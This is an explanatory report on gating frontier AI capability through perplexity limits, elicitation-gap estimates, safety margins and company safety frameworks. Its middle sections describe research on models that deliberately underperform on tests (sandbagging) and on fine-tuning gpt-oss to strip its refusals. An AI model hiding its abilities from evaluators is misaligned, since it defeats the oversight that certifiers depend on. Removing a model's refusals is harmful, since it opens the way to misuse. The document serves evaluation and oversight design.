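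He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition. This is similar to the ladder of gates, except that the limits apply to a model's prediction error instead of its training compute.

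A perplexity limit would have two practical advantages over a compute limit. First, it counts gains from better algorithms without anyone having to estimate effective compute, which matters because Pachocki thinks AI could produce a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Second, developers can track the loss during pretraining, so a certifier could require them to stop a run when the loss reached the agreed value.

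### The weaknesses of the measure

Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself:

1. Companies use different evaluation texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
2. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
3. It misses advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity.
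4. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Text is never fully predictable, and as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in ability.

The third is the most serious for a gate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, so a perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki mentions other measurements but does not choose any, and the scheme would depend on them whenever most progress came from post-training.

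The easier part of the comparison problem to solve is that models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their log-perplexities, or losses per token, are 0.80 and 1.00. That difference reflects only how the models split the text, yet it is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that began to solve open problems. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a new tokenizer, the component that splits the text, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes would remove most of this effect.

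The choice of text is harder to settle. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's scores come from a fixed snapshot of its own code. No comparable figures exist for other companies, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the code is private. Publishing the text would let them repeat it, but a developer could then train on the text and get a low score without a better model. A certifier could instead run the test itself on a secret text, but it would have to decide how much of that text should be code, conversation or science, and any mix would favour some companies' training data over others'.

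Some critics reject perplexity as a gate altogether. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues that a compression score does not track autonomy or tool misuse, and prefers testing how a model behaves in isolated environments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, similarly remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity value. Pachocki concedes that this was not clear beforehand.

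The objection is serious for a ceiling, because nobody can say how far a model is below the danger threshold without knowing where that threshold lies on the perplexity scale. A perplexity limit can still show that a developer is about to go beyond the range of models people have experience with. That is a good reason to pause and investigate, but it gives a certifier little evidence about whether the next model would be dangerous.

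Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to create limits around. Mowshowitz suggests starting with each company's progress relative to its own earlier models and leaving comparisons between companies for later. An approval gate could work this way at first, by limiting how far a developer's perplexity may fall below that of its last approved model. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, because there is little held-out data.

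### OpenAI's two principles

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for shared industry standards. The first would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

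The first principle applies even to a system that does what its makers intend. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Better safety evidence alone would therefore not justify an unlimited series of compute increases. Under the second principle, each increase goes ahead only if it meets set conditions.

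OpenAI recommends perplexity, together with other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. That suits the second principle better than the first, since Pachocki's scale has no point that corresponds to a human. To enforce a limit relative to people, a certifier would need tests that people also take, and those tests are running out.

For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, which is how well developers can follow what a model is doing and why, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. It does not say how much monitorability would be enough. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen if a company did not. Altman called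 the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

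## How much more capable can a model become after it has been tested?

A capability ceiling works only if the measured score is close to what the model could do for a determined misuser. Testers usually have a few weeks and a fixed budget, while someone who steals the model may have years and techniques that did not exist at the time of the test. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's measured capability and what it can do with better elicitation. When training compute rises in 3x steps, this gap can be as large as the gain from one step, so a certifier needs some idea of its size before trusting a score just below the ceiling.

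### Where the gap comes from

Besides better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, testers can give a model a scaffold, which is a program that divides a task into parts, stores notes and returns the results of each attempt to the model. They can also give it more inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to produce answers, so that it can think longer or make more attempts.

A model may also perform below its real ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so to avoid the restrictions that follow a high score. A developer might also cause this by training a model to hide an ability from inspectors, or by trying to remove a dangerous ability and only suppressing it.

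METR found in 2024 that the choice of elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on certain multi-step tasks, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would bring out those answers without supplying the ability itself. For example, it is reasonable to tell a model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste a French dictionary into the prompt. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because testers may not have found the right prompt.

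Fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as elicit those it already has. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes using "elicitation" only when training makes already reachable behaviour more reliable, and "creation" when training extends what the model can reach. Although the distinction does not matter to an attacker, it should matter to the certifier, because eliciting an ability may take only a handful of examples, whereas creating one may take data and chips that few attackers have.

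### Compute-equivalent gain

A better prompt and a web browser improve different test scores by different amounts, so their effects are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such improvements into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more training compute an unimproved model would have needed to do as well as the improved one. The calculation has four steps:

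1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the improvement would reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the plain model would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published results. They often found a small model with an improvement that beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound on how much extra training compute the improvement is equivalent to. For example, one team trained a second model, called a verifier, to pick the best of 100 answers to a mathematical word problem. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that had taken about 26 times the compute to train. The verifier was therefore equivalent to more than a roughly 26-fold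 increase in training compute.

Other estimates assume that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. For example, a better way of training the verifier raised a mathematics score by about 8 points. A model with 200 times the compute had scored 72 percent, 20 points more than the original. The better verifier therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 200^(8/20), or roughly 8.

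The table gives some of their results. The last column converts each gain into 3x steps.

| Improvement | Tested on | Gain | Extra training compute | Running cost | 3x steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | Many benchmarks | more than 9 | none | 10x | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning to use tools | Facts, mathematics, dates | more than 20 | 0.1% | 1x | 2.7 |
| Agent scaffold | Coding | more than 10 | none | about 80x | 2.1 |
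| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Mathematical word problems | more than 26 | 0.05% | 200x | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | A range of benchmarks | about 10 | 2.5% | 1x | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Science and technology | about 5 | 10% | 1x | 1.5 |

Most of the improvements studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. So a company that could not afford to train the model from scratch could still improve it a great deal.

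The individual figures are unreliable. The logarithmic formula gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark, which Davidson and colleagues found implausible. If extra training compute barely helps on a test, any other improvement looks very large by comparison. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well. The figure for step-by-step reasoning is probably too high, because the large model in that comparison was undertrained for its size, and data from other models gave much lower estimates. Davidson and colleagues put more weight on the overall pattern that improvements that take little compute can match one or two orders of magnitude of extra pretraining, which would be two to four steps on the ladder.

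The method is also hard to apply at a gate, where the certifier wants to know how much the best permitted model could gain. C′ then lies above the limit, so there is no model to compare against. Davidson and colleagues mention an alternative definition that avoids this problem: how much less compute an improved model needs to match an unimproved one. A developer could measure that with its smaller models, but the result would probably be too low, since larger models often benefit more from these techniques.

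The 2023 figures also describe models that lacked most of these improvements. Developers now train models to reason and use tools before testing them, so the scores already include much of the gain that used to come after testing. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 came from this kind of training.

### Larger budgets and better scaffolds

Researchers have recently measured one part of the remaining gap, inference compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models from 2025 and 2026 on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and cybersecurity, giving each model far more tokens than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the team at the UK's AI Security Institute allowed 5 million tokens per question, compared with a published norm of about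 64,000. If an attempt exceeded the amount of text a model can read at once, a summary replaced the earlier steps. In the main experiments the model could submit up to 999 answers, and in one version it received feedback on whether each answer was right.

Scores on mathematics, command-line tasks and Humanity's Last Exam kept rising as budgets increased well beyond their usual levels, and larger budgets also helped in cybersecurity. Other benchmarks responded less. Newer models generally gained more from a large budget, solving harder tasks more reliably, so a fixed budget can understate capability more with each generation. If a certifier used the same test budget at every gate, the elicitation gap could widen with each compute step while the scores still looked comparable.

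McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve over inference compute. If the curve is still climbing at the largest budget, the test has not reached the model's limit. They used deliberately simple methods, so their results are a lower bound.

The version of the test in which the model was told whether it was right is more realistic for some threats than for others. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but someone planning a biological experiment may need weeks in a laboratory. A score that depends on instant feedback would therefore overstate the biological danger.

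Spending more on a model's attempts at a task does not always improve its results. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget brought one model almost no improvement on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), published half a year later with newer models, reports that success on Cybench did rise with spending, though very unevenly between models. On a benchmark of defensive security work, extra spending made no meaningful difference. A larger budget plausibly helps only once a model can use it, for instance by recovering from a failed attempt. If so, the certifier would have to measure the effect for each new model, because results from earlier models would be a poor guide.

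Scaffolds are more awkward because they improve after the test. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems wrote scaffolds for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. On one of the two platforms, the small model's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points with scaffolds it wrote for itself and by 31 points with scaffolds written by stronger models, without any change to the model.

When training compute increases in steps, approving a model at 3C can also make the models at C more capable, since the new model can write better scaffolds for them. A gate file that covers only the newest model would miss this.

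Benchmarks can also hide the upper end of a model's capability because they report averages. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for small numbers of long, realistic tasks in which people step in to clear obstacles such as a refusal or a broken server. This raises the highest capability measured and is closer to how a misuser would work, since a criminal stuck on a login page would keep trying.

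### Models that hold back

If a model underperforms on purpose, a larger budget may not help. Researchers study this by hiding an ability in a model, so they know what there is to find. Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password on programming, mathematics, critiquing faulty code and multiple-choice questions.

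Fine-tuning on a few good answers was often enough to recover the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration could recover most of it, while the multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even when they had different passwords. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, also often worked when the researchers had no good answers to show but could check the model's own attempts. It failed when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

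The quality of the demonstrations was decisive. Training a model on answers from a weak model left it clearly short of its true ability, however many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens tests such as one in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise at a gate, where the model under test is the strongest one available. People also could not write good demonstrations of abilities beyond those of human experts.

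In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an adversarial exercise. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as frequent double negatives, to mislead investigators. A second team had to find the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity for signs of deception. After 160 person-hours, it classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly identified all three honest models as sandbaggers.

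In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They fine-tuned each model on a single correct answer from a stronger Claude model. They identified one sandbagger after its scores jumped, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. They missed the other sandbagger because they ran out of time to set up training on tasks with tools. A later analysis showed that the method would have raised that model's score by 35 percentage points on the one test where it was holding back.

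Removing sandbagging was thus easier than detecting it. Training recovered the full ability of every sandbagger, but it also improved some honest models, which made them look suspicious. The certifier at a gate does not need to know whether a model was sandbagging, though. It should compare the model's score after training with the ceiling.

That score can also be too high. The sandbagger that the investigators missed gained 35 points from training but only 13 when given its password, so the training seems to have taught it something as well as revealing what it had hidden. A ceiling on trained scores would therefore sometimes block a model for an ability it gained only from the testers' training.

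Two limits of these results are more serious for dangerous abilities. Training on other tasks did not reliably uncover a model that held back on only one, so testers need demonstrations of the task they are worried about. For weapons, they use harmless proxy tasks instead, and a model that held back only on the real task might go undetected. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with an artificial password may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. They tested ten models with one team of investigators, too few for a reliable success rate.

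Later work has looked for methods that need no retraining. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses about 40 pairs of examples to compare a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it holds back. The paper tests this method on five kinds of artificial sandbagging, but the method's robustness is limited on models whose internal representations had been scrambled as an extra defence. The method also needs examples of the model behaving honestly, which testers might not have for a real sandbagger.

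*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) lists 2025 work by Hofstätter and colleagues among efforts to recover hidden abilities through training. It is less positive about probes, simple classifiers used to detect deception in a model's internal activity, because their results vary between models and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another.

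### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most detailed published example of adversarial fine-tuning before a release concerns gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters OpenAI made freely available in August 2025. After the release, anyone could retrain the model and OpenAI could not withdraw it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before OpenAI decided whether to release it.

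OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of several million dollars ("7 figures"), but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used further reinforcement learning, run with OpenAI's internal tools. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained it on specialist questions and web browsing for biology, and on 264 hacking challenges for cybersecurity.

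They compared the result with three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

Training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. The retrained model still scored below o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. It also did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

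In cybersecurity, training hardly helped. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. Without hints, every model scored zero in the simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps. Other methods, including extra attempts and training on a stronger model's solutions, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from poor general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon, and that training on hacking problems did not fix these. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for searching source code offline but would be hard to conceal on a live system.

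OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the company's decision to release the model. OpenAI asked whether an adversary could bring the model to High capability, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well.

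One strength of the design is that the testers had better tools than most attackers would have. Another is that they did not retrain the rival models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But the training dataset was small, the scaffolds were simple, and many of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real threat. The testers also did not try a long second round of pretraining on the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out, although a comparison with o4-mini suggested that the filtering had made little difference.

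OpenAI based this decision mainly on the comparison with o3. Since o3 was already considered acceptable, a retrained model that could not match it was acceptable too. OpenAI therefore did not have to say what score would be too high. This would be an attractive rule for a gate, but it has two problems.

Approving a retrained model by comparing it with an older model has two problems. First, the best model at a new compute level will usually beat the older one, so the rule is useless for deciding whether to approve an increase in compute. Second, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could push open models up to High or Critical levels. A gate should therefore compare the retrained model with a fixed ceiling, and use older models only to help interpret the result.

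### Adversarial fine-tuning as a gate requirement

An approval gate would first need to specify which attacker is assumed to retrain the model, then what resources the attacker has and which result blocks the next step. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues for more cautious triggers when a developer plans to publish a model's parameters. It would accept higher thresholds for a closed model, because restricted access removes some of the risk. A certifier could follow this reasoning only as far as it trusted the company's security, since anyone who stole the parameters could retrain the model as if they had been published.

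For frontier models, Tse and colleagues expect the main danger to come from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining them takes a lot of compute and skill. They also note that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken a model's safety training. A business customer might therefore accidentally widen the gap between what the model did in testing and what it does afterward.

Companies' policies leave the elicitation budget vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that ties elicitation effort to the resources of the expected attackers, scores it 75 percent on this point, and notes that it could have specified the compute for fine-tuning. The gpt-oss study did better by naming a seven-figure budget. If the final pretraining run of a 10^26 model costs about $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, that budget is between 1 and 14 percent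 of the cost. The same sum would be a much smaller share of the cost of a larger run, so a gate with a fixed dollar budget would lead to less thorough testing of each new model.

For the step from C to 3C, a requirement might look like this, with purely illustrative numbers:

1. Two teams, one from the developer and one chosen by the certifier, receive full fine-tuning access to the best model at C.
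2. Each team may spend 5 percent of the model's training compute, or $5 million if that is more, and has three months.
3. Both may use any scaffold, and any stronger model that an attacker could reach.
4. They report results at several inference budgets, before and after fine-tuning.
5. The application fails if either team's best result exceeds the capability ceiling, or if scores are still rising towards it when the budget runs out.

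The second team is necessary because the developer has the best tools but would benefit from a low score. Outsiders may be keen to find a dangerous ability but lack the software for large-scale reinforcement learning or experience with the model. The certifier could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the developer to give the outside team its training software and an engineer to help run it.

Three months is reasonable because the investigators in the sandbagging game missed a model when 80 person-hours were not enough to set up one type of training. A shorter deadline would favour developers whose models are difficult to work with. The work also has to start long before the application, so developers would need to reserve chips for it.

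The fifth condition covers inconclusive tests. If performance levels off as testers spend more, that is decent evidence that further spending would not help much, at least with the methods they tried. If performance is still climbing, they know only that the model can do at least this well. Counting that result as a failure would make the developer, who can pay for more testing, bear the consequences of an unfinished test.

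Even a well-run test gives only a lower bound on worst-case capability. Davidson and colleagues concluded that protections should therefore start below the level considered dangerous. The size of that safety margin depends partly on how far the testers' skill and methods fell short. New techniques will also appear after the certifier has approved a model. Retesting old models whenever a new step is approved would reveal some of the resulting gains, and the certifier could then tighten protections on a model that had already passed.

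The requirement also creates a security risk that ordinary tests do not. Each successful round of adversarial fine-tuning produces a version of the model that is better at causing harm and no longer refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues kept theirs inside OpenAI and published only a general description of the training. With two teams, there would be two such models at every gate, and the outside team would need security as good as the developer's. A certifier could limit the exposure by having the outside team work on the developer's machines and deleting the retrained models after review, but the deletion would prevent it from repeating the tests if someone disputed the result.

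## How wide should the safety margin be?

The capability ceiling must be below the danger threshold because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. How far below depends on what can change between tests.

### Deriving the margin

Let C be the effective compute of the best tested model, and T the effective compute at which a model would reach the danger threshold. Three factors can close the gap between them:

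- Growth (s): developers may train a model with s times the effective compute before the next test.
- Later elicitation (e): after the test, people find better tools, prompts and fine-tuning methods, which are worth e times the compute.
- Mismeasurement (u): the test understated what the model could already do, by an amount worth u times the compute.

If all three happen, the strongest model just before the next test performs like one trained with C × s × e × u. The gate has to keep that product below the threshold:

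C × s × e × u < T

The safety margin is the danger threshold T divided by the training compute C. It must exceed s × e × u, where s is how much a model may grow before the next test, e is the gain from later elicitation and u is the error in the test. Suppose s is 4, e is 5 and u is 2. The margin must then exceed 4 × 5 × 2 = 40x, so a model trained with 10^26 operations could pass only if the danger threshold were above 4 × 10^27 operations.

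None of these values is excessive. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute. The two usual ways of counting training compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which uses up about half of a 2x allowance for mismeasurement (on a logarithmic scale) before accounting for anything the testers missed.

| s | e | u | Margin needed | In 3x steps |
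|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 6x | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 30x | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 40x | 3.4 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 90x | 4.1 |

With 3x steps (the row with s = 3), a certifier would have to refuse a developer about three steps before the danger threshold. If the gate capped only raw operations and algorithms improved 3x in the meantime, s would be 9 and the margin 90x.

Multiplying the factors is the safer default until several gates have produced data on the size of the errors. A developer could fairly object that the worst cases will not all happen together. If the 5 and the 2 were upper bounds on independent errors that were equally likely to go either way, the usual method of combining them (adding the squares of their logarithms and taking the square root) would give about 5.8 instead of 10, and the margin would be 23x. But those assumptions may not hold, because later techniques almost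 never make a model weaker, and a team with poor methods would probably underestimate both the current model and what others will get out of it. The growth factor needs its full value under either method, because developers will use whatever growth the gate allows.

The right value of e also depends on who holds the model. If the developer keeps it secure, e has to cover only the gains before the next test, since the developer can restrict access after a worrying result. If someone steals the parameters, the developer can't restrict access to the stolen copy, so e has to cover all the gains people discover for as long as the model is worth using. A gate could therefore allow a smaller e for a company with very strong security.

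### From a compute factor to a pass mark

A certifier sees test scores, so it has to convert the 40x margin into points. Suppose testers score a model's ability to plan a biological attack from 0 to 100, and experts place the danger threshold at 60. The best model at C scores 30, and scores have been rising by 6 points with each 3x increase in compute. The model is then five 3x steps below the threshold, or 243x in compute. A 40x margin equals about 20 points, so the capability ceiling would be 40 and the model would pass.

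Now suppose that scores begin to rise by 12 points per step. The same model is then only two and a half steps from the threshold, or about 16x in compute. The ceiling for a 40x margin would be 20, so the model would fail even though it has not changed. The certifier needs to know how fast the next models will improve, which it can only estimate from earlier ones.

That estimate is unreliable partly because abilities sometimes appear suddenly. For example, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems after a modest improvement in predicting text. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which discusses the company's first safety framework, Mowshowitz considered such jumps the biggest danger of the approach, because developers are most likely to misjudge what comes next when progress is discontinuous.

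Reasoning training causes a different problem, because it adds a great deal of ability for little compute. In 2023 Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as a model's cross-entropy loss, which barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If tests were required only after a 4x increase in effective compute measured this way, there might have been none during those years.

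Anthropic later planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mixture of tasks such as coding and science, and called this an open research question. A sharp improvement in virology alone would barely change such a measure.

### The companies' first numbers

The nearest precedents for a safety margin come from the safety policies that three AI companies published in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give a warning about 6x in effective compute before the level of concern. This buffer was larger than the 4x testing interval so that training could continue during testing.

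In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its early warning tests were meant to alert the company before a model came within a 6x increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level. The company roughly estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model only 2 to 2.5 times as large.

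OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the shortest testing interval. OpenAI would test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute rose more than 2x or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The framework set no compute buffer.

| Policy | Tests at least every | Buffer | Left for e × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x, and 3 months | 6x | 1.5x |
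| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x, and 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning | 1x |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x, or a major breakthrough | none in compute | undefined |

Anthropic's 6x buffer and 4x interval between tests left a margin of 1.5x for everything else, compared with 10x in the worked example. Google DeepMind's buffer left no margin, because a model could use up all of it before the next scheduled test.

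The comparison is a little unfair to both companies, because they had already included part of e in their thresholds. Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the threshold with further techniques costing less than 1 percent of its training cost, which is about what most of the improvements studied by Davidson and colleagues cost. Google DeepMind counted any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding. But neither could include methods that nobody foresaw, and Anthropic counted only the best techniques it knew.

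OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of a buffer. In one example scenario, staff discover a much better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then pauses training until it has protections in place. A forecast can be updated for a new technique faster than a fixed factor can, but the size of the margin depends on the forecasters' skill.

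### How long a 6x buffer lasts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) estimates that effective compute grew about 35x a year from 2018 to 2024. That figure is the product of 4.2x from more training compute, 2.8x from better algorithms, and, by an informal estimate, about 3x from improvements after pretraining. Anthropic would have regarded two years of such progress in one year, or roughly 1,000x, as a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a slower illustration, in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each rise 3x, for a combined 9x.

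The table converts these rates into time, rounded to the nearest month.

| Growth a year | What it includes | 4x interval | 6x buffer | 40x margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Raw training compute only | 12 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 9x | Compute and algorithms, as illustrated in 2026 | 8 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 35x | Compute, algorithms and post-training, 2018–2024 | 5 months | 6 months | 12 months |
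| 1,000x | Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months |

At 35x growth a year, a 6x buffer lasts about six months. The 1.5x that Anthropic had left lasts about six weeks, and the tests could easily take that long.

After a halt, growth would slow because the gate would limit compute, but it would not stop. If post-training improvements alone continued at 3x a year, they would use up a 6x buffer in about 20 months without any larger training run. The margin a certifier approved at one gate could therefore be gone if the developer applied for the next one two years later.

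For this reason, a gate needs a time limit as well as a compute limit, and the time limit has to be short enough for the current pace of progress. OpenAI's 2025 policy describes a level of automated AI research at which a jump like the one from o1 to o3 might take only four weeks. Testing every three months would then miss about two generations between tests.

### Why the companies dropped or loosened them

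Anthropic removed its 6x buffer in October 2024, after 13 months. It explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer required. At the same time, the company kept the 4x interval but extended the time limit from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had forced its teams to run frequent tests instead of doing thorough ones and improving their methods.

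Anthropic did not discuss how the two changes are related. Post-training gains of 3x a year amount to about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. With 4x growth as well, the old three-month schedule needed a buffer of at least 5.3x, slightly less than the 6x it had. The new six-month schedule needed at least 6.9x, so the longer interval would have made the old buffer too small even if every test had been perfect.

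The 2024 policy replaced the fixed buffer with a judgement. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This wording leaves out surprising techniques and techniques that only a well-equipped group could use, and a safety margin should cover both. Anthropic did allow some headroom for a model that someone might steal or fine-tune in the months after testing, but admitted that the amount needed is very difficult to estimate.

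In other respects the new procedure was stricter. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. If a model was only just below, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual 4x increase. But outsiders could no longer compare the company's results with a stated margin.

OpenAI's 2x interval lasted 16 months. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) omits it, and the list of changes does not mention its removal. OpenAI now tests models mainly before deployment, and also at a checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk before deployment. It explained that it was releasing models more often, since advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, and that it needed automated tests that could keep up.

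That is a good argument against relying on a 2x compute trigger, which would miss many of these gains, but a weaker argument for having no fixed trigger during training. A gate has to approve a run before it begins, so a rule that starts with deployment would come too late. OpenAI also treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound and accounts for this uncertainty, but it doesn't specify how much margin to add.

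Google DeepMind has since defined more of its warnings as capability levels. Version 2.0 of its framework refers to models flagged by an "alert threshold". According to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate protections when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. A lower level like this works as a safety margin that nobody has to convert into compute. But the distance between the two levels is a matter of judgement, so a model might cross both between tests.

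The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Earlier versions linked each capability threshold to a fixed set of protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The new version recommends that all developers make strong arguments that their systems are safe, but Anthropic does not promise to follow all of its industry-wide recommendations alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing protections.

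Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick and easy biology tests, and it was often unsure whether they had crossed a threshold. It applied the stronger protections as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies to act.

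Some critics understood the old policy as a binding promise to stop, and at least one says that Anthropic employees had described it that way. Under its own, more limited exception, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming the facts, announcing the change and assessing that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

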